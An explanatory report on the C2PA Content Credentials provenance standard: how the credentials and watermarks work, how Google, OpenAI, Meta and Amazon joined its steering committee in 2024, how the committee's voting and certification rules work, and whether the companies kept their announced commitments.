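# How Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the C2PA steering committee

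## What is C2PA, and who ran it before 2024?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a standards body that publishes Content Credentials, a technical format for recording the provenance of a digital file, meaning its origin and editing history. The file can be a photograph, video, sound recording or document. Five technology companies and the BBC founded the coalition in February 2021. A steering committee of members governs it, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon each took a seat between February and September 2024.

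A company can sit on the C2PA steering committee without shipping any products that support the standard. It can also attach credentials to every file its products make but never display them in its own apps. Readers therefore can't tell from the news that a company has "joined C2PA" whether or how it uses the standard. How much remains uncertain depends on what a credential is and how easily a file can lose one.

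### How a Content Credential works

A camera, editing program or AI image generator that supports the standard records facts about each file it produces, including when it made the file, with what tool, and whether an AI system did the work. C2PA calls each of these statements an assertion. The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion, and anyone may add more (C2PA, 2025). Two kinds are compulsory in every credential. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other uses a hash to tie the record to the file.

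A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a different one. C2PA says in its plain-language explainer that there is practically no chance of another file matching, by accident or by design. So the tool calculates the picture's hash and stores it among the assertions to identify the one file that the record belongs to.

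Next the tool links the assertions together in a structure called the claim, and signs it. A digital signature needs a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The owner keeps one private and publishes the other. The tool uses the private key to calculate a signature from the claim, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the claim and could only have been made with the private key. If someone later alters the claim, or any assertion under it, the check fails. Engineers call the assertions, claim and signature together a C2PA Manifest, but the coalition prefers that everyone else use the term Content Credential.

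A valid signature shows that the holder of some key signed the record, but not who the holder is. A certificate identifies the holder. It is a small file in which a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, states that a public key belongs to a named party. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, which another authority may vouch for in turn, forming a chain. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Software that checks Content Credentials follows the chain until it reaches an authority on the trust list, which is C2PA's list of the authorities it accepts. If the chain ends anywhere else, the signature may be mathematically valid, but no authority that C2PA accepts has vouched for the signer. The specification had no official trust list until version 2.0, in January 2024.

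Certificates expire, which would make old photographs harder to verify. To prevent this, the tool can ask an outside time-stamping service to sign a statement that the file and its credential existed at a given time. Checking software can then accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired.

### One picture, three steps

Suppose someone uses a prompt to make a picture of a flooded high street with an image generator. The generator records a "created" action, fills in a field that marks the picture as AI-generated, hashes the picture and signs the claim. It may also record the prompt. The finished credential is stored in the image file, alongside the pixel data.

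The user then opens the file in an editing program that supports the standard, crops it and darkens the sky. These changes break the first hash, as they should, but the program has already checked the first credential and recorded the result. When the user saves the file, the program writes a second credential with its own list of actions, a new hash of the edited picture and its own signature. The second credential includes the generator's credential as an "ingredient", the standard's word for earlier versions and component parts. Anyone who opens the file in checking software now sees both steps.

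The file no longer contains the uncropped original, so nobody who receives it later can recalculate the first hash. They have to rely on the editing program's record that it matched at the time. The history is only as reliable as the programs that handled the file, and it can have gaps. If the user had cropped the file in a program that doesn't support the standard, no credential would mention the crop. C2PA's position is that whoever signs next implicitly vouches for whatever happened in between.

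Finally, a friend takes a screenshot and posts it. The phone saves the pixels on its display as a new file, without the original's credential. A checker that opens the screenshot finds no signature, rather than a broken one, just as it would with a photo that never had a credential. Social networks can unintentionally cause the same loss when they resize and recompress uploads. C2PA concedes that platforms that don't support the standard may routinely remove or corrupt credentials this way.

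The cryptography protects a credential while it is attached but does very little to stop someone from removing it. The coalition's explainer addresses whether people should distrust media without credentials, and its answer begins with "Maybe". Adding credentials is voluntary, and a file without one could be a forgery, a screenshot or a photo from an old camera.

### What a valid credential proves

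When every check succeeds, the viewer knows that a particular party signed the record and that neither the record nor the file has changed since. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases trust decisions on the signer's identity. The signer is normally the camera or software, not the person using it. To protect privacy, the core standard leaves out human identity, though extensions let people add it. Privacy is still a concern because cameras and media software built on the standard automatically generate and trace many kinds of metadata, as the World Privacy Forum, a research group, points out in a report on how C2PA affects privacy and identity.

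A valid credential doesn't show that the content is true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a newspaper can sign a picture it has misunderstood. C2PA says that checking software establishes whether the record is "well-formed and free from tampering" and whether the signer is on a known list, but not whether the signer's assertions are correct. If a badly built tool labelled AI pictures as photographs, the hash and the signature would still pass verification.

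A viewer could learn from a credential that an AI system made the picture of the flooded high street, but only if the credential was still attached and the viewer had an app that shows it.

### Watermarks

Invisible watermarks are another way to address the screenshot problem. They are changes to the pixels or sound that are too slight for people to notice but that a matching detector can pick up. Google's SynthID is one such system. A screenshot copies the watermark along with the pixels, although whether a detector can still read it after cropping and compression depends on the method. Watermarks hold less information than credentials, which can carry a long editing history with tool names and times. The watermarks that C2PA describes carry an identifier.

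C2PA treats watermarks and credentials as complementary. The identifier in a watermark can point to a copy of the credential in an online store, so software can recover a credential that is missing from the file. C2PA calls a credential with this kind of backup "durable". Software can also search the store with a fingerprint, which it computes from the picture's features without altering the picture. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. All of this is optional, and C2PA runs no central store, so a backup exists only where a company has chosen to keep one.

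### The founding

C2PA grew out of two older projects. Adobe, The New York Times Company and Twitter set up the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in late 2019, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter Joins Coalition of Media/Tech Companies Combating Fake News* (2021). The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times and Microsoft led Project Origin. The CAI started with people who make pictures and the tools they use, while Project Origin started with news publishers and aimed to show that a report had reached the reader as the publisher released it. Both needed a format for signed provenance records, and two rival formats would have forced every camera maker and website to choose between them.

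On 22 February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic announced C2PA, a single body to do the technical work for both the CAI and Project Origin. C2PA (2021) said this would unify specifications "under a single entity", while the CAI and Project Origin would continue to work on adoption, prototypes and education. The new coalition got its legal form from the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), a Linux Foundation affiliate that provides new standards groups with a legal entity and ready-made contracts. The JDF membership agreement lists the six founders as the initial steering committee, with Andrew Jenks as chairperson.

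The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) still exists, and people often confuse it with C2PA, partly because Adobe helped found both. The CAI promotes Content Credentials and gives away open-source software for creating and reading them, but it does not write the standard. Its *Membership* page describes membership as free and open to all, and its *5,000 members* post is named for the size of its community. C2PA is much smaller, with over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals according to its white paper of September 2025. C2PA's own publicity can add to the confusion. An anniversary notice of February 2026 on its *News* page credited "more than 6,000 members and affiliates" with live uses of Content Credentials, a figure that can hardly refer to C2PA's own membership.

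The founders were a deliberate mix of organizations that together covered much of the route from the device that captures an image to the person who looks at it. They wanted provenance to run unbroken along that route. Arm designs the processors in most smartphones, and in *New C2PA Standards Group to Fight Disinformation* it offered a view from "the bottom of the hardware stack", meaning the point of capture. Intel also made chips. Truepic had built secure photo capture into a smartphone, Adobe sold editing software, and the BBC published news.

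Generative AI was a side issue at this stage. Arm opened its post with three cases of deception, and only one was a deepfake, a video in which the actor Jordan Peele supplied the voice of Barack Obama. The others were a photograph of an iced-over ship with a false caption and a video edited to make a politician look drunk. A record of where and when the ship photograph was taken would have helped show that the caption was false. The founders had uses like this in mind. The AI companies joined later because of a fairly different use, labelling the output of image generators.

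### The committee from 2021 to 2023

None of the six founders ran a social network as its main business, though Microsoft owned LinkedIn. Twitter, a social network, joined C2PA on 13 May 2021. It had worked with the CAI since 2019 and had co-written its technical white paper, and C2PA (2021) gave it the job of ensuring that the standard would work "at social media scale". The coalition released a draft specification that September and version 1.0 in January 2022. By then, C2PA reported, its wider membership included the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, the human rights group WITNESS, and Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web traffic.

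Sony, which makes cameras, joined the C2PA steering committee on 16 March 2022, bringing it to eight members. C2PA's release, *Industry Leaders Advancing Digital Media Transparency and Global Adoption of Content Provenance* (2022), still listed Arm and Twitter among them.

The next newcomer was Publicis Groupe, a French advertising company with around 90,000 employees, which joined on 5 June 2023. By then the coalition's emphasis had shifted towards AI. Version 1.3 of the specification, from April 2023, included features for disclosing the use of generative AI, and the coalition cited the rapid growth of AI as a reason the standard had become urgent. C2PA (2023) listed only Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Sony and Truepic alongside Publicis, and no longer included Arm and Twitter. C2PA (2024), which announced Google's arrival in February 2024, named the same seven organisations.

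Both companies therefore seem to have given up their seats during the fifteen months between the Sony and Publicis announcements. C2PA's news archive has no notice of either departure and no entries at all for those months, so the dates are hard to narrow further. The charter did not require an announcement, since it lets a member withdraw by writing to the chairperson. No public explanation from the coalition or either company has been found.

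Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022, in the middle of the gap, may explain why the company left the committee. Twitter also left the CAI after the sale, without giving a reason. This evidence is circumstantial, and Twitter could have left the committee before the sale. The company has since renamed itself X. As of November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* page lists an "X" among the Contributor Members, the lowest of three levels, but doesn't show whether this is the social network.

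The same page lists Arm as a General Member, the middle level, which lets a company take part in the technical work without a seat on the committee. Arm may have moved down a level, or it may have left and rejoined. Intel, the other chip company among the founders, was still on the committee when Google joined and has since moved down to Contributor.

At the end of 2023, the committee consisted of Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Publicis, Sony and Truepic. Its members were strong in producing content, with businesses in cameras, chips, editing software, news and advertising. The BBC also distributed content to the public through its own outlets, and Microsoft did so through Bing and LinkedIn, but since Twitter's exit the committee had included no company whose main business was a social network.

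## When and why did the four companies join, and what did they announce?

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee within just over seven months, taking it from seven members to eleven. Meta is mainly a social network company, which the committee had lacked since Twitter left. Google owns YouTube, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Amazon's cloud business sells image generation and video processing to other companies.

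C2PA announced each company's arrival in a press release. The four releases are worded similarly, but the companies made quite different promises in them, and some promised very little.

| Company | Joined | Already doing | New on joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 February 2024 | SynthID watermarks, background information on images in Search, YouTube labels for altered or synthetic video | Would help develop and promote the standard; "actively exploring" its use in products |
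| OpenAI | 7 May 2024 | Attaching Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images | Would help develop and promote the standard; planned to mark Sora video on public release |
| Meta | 5 September 2024 | Using Content Credentials to help label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | No new product promise |
| Amazon | 12 September 2024 | Invisible watermarks on Titan images | Would start attaching Content Credentials to Titan images; working on support in a video service |

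### The four announcements

Google was the vaguest about products. According to C2PA (2024), Google would work with the other members on the standard and help make Content Credentials better known, with YouTube taking part, but it was only "actively exploring" how to use them in its own services. In the same release, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president of trust and safety, went further and said Google was excited to "incorporate the latest version of the C2PA standard", but she didn't name a product. In an ABC News report published the same day, Saliba's *Google joins effort to increase transparency online with new digital standard* (2024), she had nothing specific to share about how Google would use the technology but hoped to have more in the coming months.

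Seven months later Google was still "actively exploring" where to use credentials, though by then it had named Ads, Search and YouTube as possible places. It wrote this in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), a set of reports by companies that had signed an agreement on AI and elections.

OpenAI, by contrast, started using C2PA metadata before it joined the steering committee. In the week that Google joined, OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT and from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, now carried the metadata. It joined the committee three months later. By then, C2PA (2024) reported, OpenAI was attaching credentials to images that its DALL·E 3 model created or edited. It also planned to attach them to video from Sora, its text-to-video model, once Sora was ready for the public. The plan had no date, and in September 2024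 Sora was still a small research preview. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's chair, called OpenAI a "long-time supporter" that had now "deepened their engagement".

Meta's existing work, by contrast, consisted of reading credentials that other companies' tools had written. In February 2024 it announced that it would support Content Credentials as one way to identify AI images on its platforms. In May it began labelling images from other companies' generators when it detected what it calls industry-shared signals. The label read "AI info", and Meta told viewers whether it came from such a signal or from the uploader's disclosure. In September, the month it joined the committee, Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI tools had only edited.

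C2PA (2024) presented Meta's seat as a continuation of this labelling. Meta made no new product promises, including any to attach Content Credentials to images from its own generator. In its accord report that month, Meta described a visible label and an invisible watermark for those images, but no Content Credentials.

Only Amazon made a firm new promise about a product. It "will begin attaching" credentials to images from versions 1 and 2 of Titan Image Generator, a model it sells to business customers, according to C2PA (2024). Titan images already had an invisible watermark by default. Amazon was also "working to incorporate" credentials in AWS Elemental MediaConvert, a service that converts video files into the formats that broadcasters and different kinds of screen need, but it gave no date. This is arguably more useful than adding credentials to generated images, because conversion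 is one of the routine steps in which a file can lose its credential. Amazon expected news organisations and sports broadcasters to use the feature to check the origin of footage and let their distributors do the same.

None of the four companies promised in these releases to preserve the credentials on files that users upload. They also made no new promises to show credentials to the public in their own apps, unless Google's exploration is taken to include that.

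Meta was not yet on the steering committee when Google joined in February 2024, though some press coverage that month said it was. MediaPost's *Google Joins C2PA Steering Committee, Adobe General Counsel Calls It 'Major Milestone'* has Google joining "Adobe, Meta, Microsoft and others." C2PA left Meta out of the member lists in both its Google and OpenAI releases, and announced it as a new member in September. The mistake probably came from Meta's announcement, the same week Google joined, about detecting AI images, which mentioned the C2PA standard.

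Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation* makes a similar mistake. It says Meta, OpenAI and Google all announced plans to label AI content using C2PA's standards. This was true of Meta and roughly true of OpenAI, which was adding metadata rather than visible labels, but Google had only said it was looking into it.

### Why they joined

All four companies gave much the same public reason for joining, which was that people should be able to tell when AI has made or changed what they are looking at. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke of "building trust in the authenticity of what people see and hear online". Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president of policy, said that people want transparency about AI content. These statements may well be sincere, but they don't explain why the companies didn't join earlier, since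 C2PA had already existed for three years.

Image generators had improved and spread in the meantime. Charlie Halford, a research engineer at the BBC, said that generative AI "lit a fire under C2PA" because the standard was one of the few things that could help people understand where content came from (Pennington, 2025, *Content Credentials breaks through but can it achieve industrial scale?*). Deepfakes were also in the news in early 2024. Saliba's report on Google opened with the recent cases of fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift and a cloned voice of President Biden.

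In July 2023, the four companies also agreed to a set of voluntary commitments with the White House, along with Microsoft, Anthropic and Inflection, as PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*. One commitment was to develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both", according to the text Digital Watch reproduces in *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*.

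These commitments probably pushed the companies to act, but they don't explain why the companies chose C2PA. The words "or both" allowed a company to meet the commitment with watermarks alone, and Google and Amazon each had a watermark before they joined. Anthropic and Inflection made the same commitment, and neither is on C2PA's current membership list. But their best-known products at the time were text chatbots, so a commitment about pictures and sound affected them less.

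Technology companies announced the second agreement, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists all four companies among the 20 signatories, along with TikTok, X, Snap and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to support ways of identifying realistic AI images or certifying where content came from, and gave C2PA's standard and SynthID as examples. They would also work "toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic AI content. The accord says platforms would try to detect deceptive election content, for example by reading the identifiers that AI companies attach, which Meta was preparing to do.

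The accord explains some of the four companies' decisions better than others. Google took its seat eight days before the accord was announced, and OpenAI started marking images at about the same time as Google joined, so the signing can't have prompted either step. But the companies may already have been negotiating the text, and Google was certainly thinking about the coming elections, which Richardson told ABC News gave "urgency" to the search for an industry-wide solution. In September 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI each listed its C2PA seat as progress under the accord. This is good evidence that they found the seats useful for showing they had kept their word, but weaker evidence that they joined for that reason, since companies naturally include anything relevant in a progress report.

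The accord explains very little about why Amazon joined. It excludes models intended mainly for business customers, and C2PA described Titan Image Generator as a model for enterprise customers. Amazon also has no entry in the September progress update. A commercial motive seems likelier, since broadcasters and other business customers might pay for tools that prove where footage came from. Amazon did not give this motive itself, and it is inferred from the products Amazon chose.

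The accord had little force. Digiday called its commitments "mostly symbolic" and pointed out that it had no accountability tools. Anthropic, IBM, Inflection and Snap also signed it, but none of them is on C2PA's current list.

Neither agreement required a seat on the committee, and companies can use the standard without one. OpenAI wrote credentials and Meta read them for months before they joined. A seat mainly adds influence over the specification, through rights that General and Contributor Members don't have. Meta told the accord's organisers that it had joined "to help guide the development of the C2PA provenance specification", and Richardson spoke of Google helping to shape the solution. The best explanation for why the companies wanted seats is probably that they expected to read or write credentials on a vast number of files, and so had an interest in what the standard would require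 of them.

Laws on AI labelling may also have mattered, but the evidence from 2024 is thin. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force that August, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, but none of the four companies mentioned it in its joining release. OpenAI reported in September that it had endorsed a California bill on provenance standards, so it was at least following the legislation. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's new-year review, contains the clearest statement about regulation. It credits AI transparency rules with speeding up adoption in 2025, but all four companies had their seats by then.

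### TikTok's promotion and Intel's move down

After Amazon joined, C2PA announced no new steering member for 22 months. On 27 July 2026, TikTok moved up from General Member to the steering committee. It had started reading Content Credentials in May 2024 to recognise and label AI-generated images and videos, and by that September it had also begun attaching them to TikTok content.

C2PA (2026) gave this experience as the reason for welcoming TikTok onto the committee. It reported that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total includes content labelled through invisible watermarks or by creators themselves, so it doesn't show how many labels came from Content Credentials. By then the coalition had a new chair, Clement Wolf, who had spoken to ABC News as a Google executive on the day Google joined.

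Intel, by contrast, left the steering committee. It was still a steering member on 12 September 2024, when C2PA named it in the Amazon release, but by late November 2026 it was a Contributor Member, two levels down. There seems to be no public record that would narrow the date further. C2PA's news archive has no notice of the change, but that doesn't mean much because the archive has no entries between October 2024 and January 2026. Intel's reasons are unknown.

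TikTok has joined the committee and Intel has left, so it again has eleven members: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Four of the six founders remain.

### Who else belongs, and who doesn't

Below the steering committee, C2PA listed 37 General Members and about 450 Contributors in late November 2026. The General Members include most of the well-known camera makers (Canon, Fujifilm, Leica and Nikon) and several phone makers (Samsung, Huawei and vivo). Bloomberg, the Associated Press and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, are also General Members. The Contributors include Runway, which makes an AI video generator, and Synthesia and HeyGen, which make videos with artificial presenters.

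Apple, Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list under those names. Among device makers, Apple's absence stands out most because many of its competitors have joined. Midjourney runs a popular image generator, and xAI makes the Grok chatbot.

Companies that aren't listed as members may still use the standard. Anthropic, which has no listed membership, attaches Content Credentials to image files that its Claude models generate, such as PNGs and JPEGs, and offers a free tool for checking them. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* links this to the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, which Anthropic has signed. Anthropic has thus gone further in using the standard than Google had when it joined the committee.

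### The figure of 6,000 members

C2PA's roster adds up to roughly 500 members, so most of the 6,000 "members and affiliates" that C2PA (2026) counted in its anniversary notice almost certainly came from the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe runs. In September 2024, Adobe reported that the CAI had more than 3,300 members. The CAI welcomed its 4,000th member late that year and reached 5,000 eight months later. In its new-year review for 2026, it reported "more than 6,000 members", the same figure that C2PA used a few weeks later. C2PA didn't define "affiliates", but the term presumably covers these people and organisations.

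Even if the 6,000 figure counts both groups, it doesn't support C2PA's claim that all of them had live applications of Content Credentials, because the CAI doesn't require members to have one. The figure is a plausible measure of how many have signed up to support the idea, but C2PA didn't publish how many of them had a working application.

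## What does a steering committee seat allow and oblige a company to do?

A seat on the steering committee gives a company one vote on every C2PA specification, and a say in whom the coalition admits and how it certifies products. In return, the company pays an annual fee and accepts limits on what it can disclose. It doesn't have to use Content Credentials in any of its products.

These terms come from a package of contracts that the Joint Development Foundation (JDF) supplies to its projects. The newest known edition is version 6.0 of the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), dated 29 October 2025. It appears to be available only on a mirror site, while the Linux Foundation's own site has the older version 5.0.1. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined in 2024, so they must have signed an earlier edition. However, the steering committee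 can adopt a new edition for all members, and it takes effect 30 days later.

The Joint Development Foundation has little to do with how C2PA uses these contracts. It does not get involved in projects directly, and only checks that they comply with its non-profit status and policies.

### The three levels

| | Steering | General | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to join | By invitation | By application | Open |
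| Annual fee | $35,000 | $5,000 | None |
| Working groups | All | All | Those the steering committee designates |
| Vote in a working group when consensus fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote on final specifications | Yes | No | No |

The routes into each level come from C2PA (2025), and the rest comes from version 6.0 of the agreement. The steering fee has risen by about 30% from $27,000 in version 5.0.1, while the General fee has stayed the same. Steering and General Members must also hold a separate Linux Foundation membership.

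If all 11 Steering Members and 37 General Members pay the listed fees, C2PA takes in $570,000 a year, about two thirds of it from the steering committee. The main barrier to joining the committee is the need for an invitation. The fee is unlikely to keep many companies out, since Samsung and Bloomberg, both General Members, could easily afford it.

The steering committee makes most of the coalition's major decisions. It approves new members, sets up working groups and can adopt policies that bind everyone. It directs how the Linux Foundation spends the fees, though the foundation has the final say. The committee must approve any specification before it goes to another standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It can also expel a member or close C2PA down.

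### From draft to final specification

Specifications start in the Technical Working Group. Suppose a camera maker proposes a new way to record which lens took a picture. The group first approves a document containing the proposal as a draft, and all further work is based on that draft. When the members think it is ready, they approve it again.

The steering committee must then wait at least 30 days before considering the draft. During those 30 days, companies in the working group can give notice that they are withholding particular patents from the free licence that normally covers the standard. If the committee approves the draft, it becomes a final specification and the chair publishes it. Spelling corrections and new explanatory examples don't require this wait.

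The committee can therefore veto a specification, but under the charter it cannot issue one that the working group hasn't approved. Steering Members may also sit in every working group, so they can shape the text before they vote on it.

### How the committee votes

The committee tries to decide everything by consensus, which the charter defines as "general agreement and the absence of sustained opposition". Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and the chair judges whether the committee has reached it. If it hasn't, a motion needs votes from at least 75% of active members.

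Under version 6.0, a company is active if, in the last three months, it took part in at least one meeting, electronic vote or consensus decision, or proposed a contribution. Version 5.0.1 required a company to take part in at least half of the last four meetings. Each company has one vote, however many people it sends, and shares that vote with any company it controls, so Google and YouTube have one vote between them. The 75% threshold is a share of all active members, not just those who vote, so an active member that doesn't vote has the same effect as one that votes no.

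Before Google joined, the committee had seven members. If all seven were active, the three-quarters threshold meant that a motion needed six votes to pass and any two members could block it. With eleven active members, a motion needs nine votes and any three members can block it.

Any three of the four companies that joined in 2024 (Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon) can therefore block a motion by acting together. The four together are five votes short of passing one. The other seven members need two votes from these four to pass a motion, even if all seven agree.

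The committee can also be divided by who makes AI models. Six members train their own generative models and release them to customers or the public: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TikTok would be a seventh if its creator, the Chinese company ByteDance, is counted, since ByteDance develops video generators. Six or seven votes are easily enough to block a stricter rule on marking AI content, for example, but too few to pass a weaker one. The BBC, Publicis, Sony and Truepic together have four votes, enough to block a weaker rule.

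The committee can also vote to move a Steering Member down to General Member when its current term ends. The company concerned can't vote, and eight of the other ten members must agree. This rule doesn't provide for a move straight down to Contributor, Intel's current level, so Intel more likely chose to move down than lost a vote, though this is only an inference from the charter.

### The chair

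The chair is important because it can declare a consensus. It also organises meetings and votes, manages the finances and presents finished drafts to the committee. A Steering Member that thinks the committee has broken its procedures can appeal to the chair, but the charter makes no exception for complaints about the chair's own conduct. The main safeguards are that disputes over substance can go to a vote and that the committee can appoint a new chair.

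Andrew Jenks was C2PA's first chair. Axios' *Inside the battle to label digital content as AI-generated media spreads* (2024) described him as a media provenance specialist at Microsoft. Version 6.0 of the agreement lists him as executive director. By July 2026 the chair was Clement Wolf, a director of responsible AI strategy at Google, according to *Clement Wolf*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF.

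C2PA doesn't seem to have published the date of the change. It came after May 2024, when the coalition still called Jenks its chair. His title in version 6.0 suggests that he had handed over the chair by October 2025. He could have held both posts for a time, since he signed version 5.0.1 as chairperson but the email address beside his name already began with "executivedirector".

### What members must do

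Apart from the fee, the heaviest obligation concerns patents. A company might own a patent on a technique that every product must use to follow the standard. Without an agreement, it could wait until the standard was popular and then charge everyone for a licence. Version 5.0.1 prevents this with the patent policy of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Companies in the working group agree to license such patents free of charge.

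A company can exclude a patent by giving notice before the specification is final, which lets the group design around the patent. Version 6.0 adds limits to this right. A company can't exclude a patent that covers its own proposal unless it withdraws the proposal within 30 days. If it passes up one chance to exclude a patent, it can't use a later chance to exclude it for the same material. If it leaves C2PA, its patent promises still cover anything that was in a draft before it left.

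A company makes these patent promises by joining a working group. A steering committee member that never joined one would vote on specifications without licensing any patents under these terms, while a Contributor that did join would have to license its patents despite having no vote on the result. This difference may not matter much in practice, because a company that cares about the standard will probably want engineers in the working group.

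On copyright, members must have the rights to any text they contribute, and under version 5.0.1 they release it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. Only the steering committee can change the patent and copyright terms, according to the Joint Development Foundation's *FAQ*.

Members also accept an unusual disclosure rule. Nothing they say in meetings is confidential, even if they label it confidential, but they need approval from the committee or the working group to make unpublished information public. A company can therefore share what it learns with its product teams but not with a journalist. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out how any company has voted.

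### No duty to use the standard

Version 5.0.1 states that no member "is obligated to announce or market any products or services" based on the project. Google was within these terms when it joined the steering committee while only exploring how it might use credentials.

Version 6.0 drops the sentence along with the rest of its section on antitrust law (the rules against rivals colluding), and refers instead to the JDF's separate antitrust policy. It is unclear whether that policy repeats the sentence. The *Antitrust Policy* (2017) of LF Projects, a related Linux Foundation body, may indicate what the JDF's policy says. It makes all standards voluntary and leaves participants free to make or sell any product, but it doesn't govern C2PA.

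Whether a clause excuses members from building anything probably makes little difference, because Version 6.0 doesn't require them to build anything. To require members to ship products, the committee would have to adopt a policy, which three of the eleven companies could block.

### Control over the trust list

Anyone may build a tool that writes Content Credentials without joining C2PA or paying a licence fee, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. But software that checks these credentials also checks who issued the tool's certificate. C2PA has a second kind of control here, which has grown since the four companies joined.

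C2PA kept the trust list internally and unofficially until it opened the conformance program in June 2025. The program certifies certificate authorities and products that write or check credentials. A certificate authority on the trust list may issue certificates only to approved products. To be approved, a product that checks credentials must consult the same list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. On 1 January 2026, C2PA froze the interim list that early products used.

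Suppose a volunteer writes a free photo editor that follows the specification perfectly but never applies to the program. The editor can sign its files, but approved checking software can't treat the signer as trusted because the editor's certificate isn't on C2PA's list.

Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and submit diagrams and documents showing how the product works, including how it creates and stores its keys. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels, the higher for products with stronger security. The certificate records the level, so software that checks a signed file can read the level from it. C2PA can also revoke a listing, according to Perry and Scouten's November 2025 conference presentation, *C2PA & CAWG*.

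The steering committee is the governing authority for C2PA's conformance program, and a Conformance Task Force administers it, according to ToIP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a briefing on a talk by Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design the program. The task force had three co-chairs in 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* names two of them, Sherif Hanna of Google and Yogesh Deshpande of Arm. Companies on either body therefore help set the tests for their own products, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was among the first to pass. This overlap is common in industry certification, where the people who know the technology best usually work for the companies that sell it, but it is a good reason to want outside assessors.

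When the certification program opened, it had no outside assessors, and applicants vouched for their own compliance. Perry admitted that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". By November 2025, he and Scouten had listed independent assessment and two more assurance levels for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), published in July, tells buyers that certification is an "independent signal" of a correct product. That description seems too strong unless outside assessors had started work by then.

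The trust list gives C2PA only limited control. Any certificate authority that meets C2PA's published policy can apply to join it, and software outside the program can use any list. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps its own list of verified news publishers under a separate certificate policy.

### Do large companies dominate C2PA?

Nine of the C2PA's eleven Steering Members are large commercial companies: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony and TikTok. The other two are the BBC, a public broadcaster, and Truepic, a much smaller firm. Passing a motion takes nine votes, so the large companies can pass one without the BBC and Truepic, but only if all nine agree.

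The companies on the steering committee won't always agree. Google, Meta and TikTok compete for the same advertising, and Sony's camera customers may want to distinguish their photographs from the output of OpenAI's models. The voting rules allow large companies to dominate as a group, but no company can pass or block anything alone.

Small organisations can join C2PA for free as Contributors, but this gives them little power. A Contributor can argue against a proposal in any working group open to it, and sustained opposition may prevent a consensus. The group can then decide the matter by a vote that excludes Contributors.

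General Members, which include the human rights group WITNESS, are in a better position. Another civil society group, the Partnership on AI, is a Contributor. If all 48 Steering and General Members joined the working group and stayed active, a draft would need 36 votes to pass. The 37 General Members could pass it on their own, since the steering committee's companies would have 11 votes, two too few to block it. It is very unlikely that so many General Members would join and all agree. Even if they did, the draft would go to the steering committee, where three companies could stop it and WITNESS has no vote.

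The consensus rule protects a minority from a narrow majority, but at the final stage it protects only minorities that have seats on the committee. Outsiders depend on a member such as the BBC to argue for them, and the BBC would need two allies to block a decision.

Open licensing is a stronger reply, because the patent and copyright terms stop members from charging for the standard and benefit C2PA's critics as much as its members. Unhappy users could copy the specification and publish their own version, but they couldn't use C2PA's trademarks, which the JDF owns, and the patent promises might not cover their changes. They would also have to persuade makers of checking software to accept a new trust list, which would probably be the hardest part.

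On balance, large companies dominate C2PA in formal power. They hold enough votes to approve specifications and set the terms of certification, and seats are by invitation only. It is much harder to judge whether they have used that power against smaller members' interests, because the disclosure rule keeps most of the evidence private.

The trust list deserves more scrutiny than it has had. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon's report for the World Privacy Forum, does not review the conformance program, but it warns that people can trust a file less simply because it lacks C2PA metadata. If so, the committee's decisions about certification could also affect photographers and publishers who have never joined C2PA or used its standard.

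## Have the companies done what they announced?

Google and OpenAI have largely kept their promises to add Content Credentials to files. Problems arise when people upload those files to social networks. In a 2025 newspaper test, all eight platforms removed the credentials from a video, and two later audits found that platforms missed much of the AI content they had promised to label. Meta joined the committee on the basis of its labelling, yet Instagram did worst in the more recent audit. Amazon is harder to judge because these tests did not include its tools.

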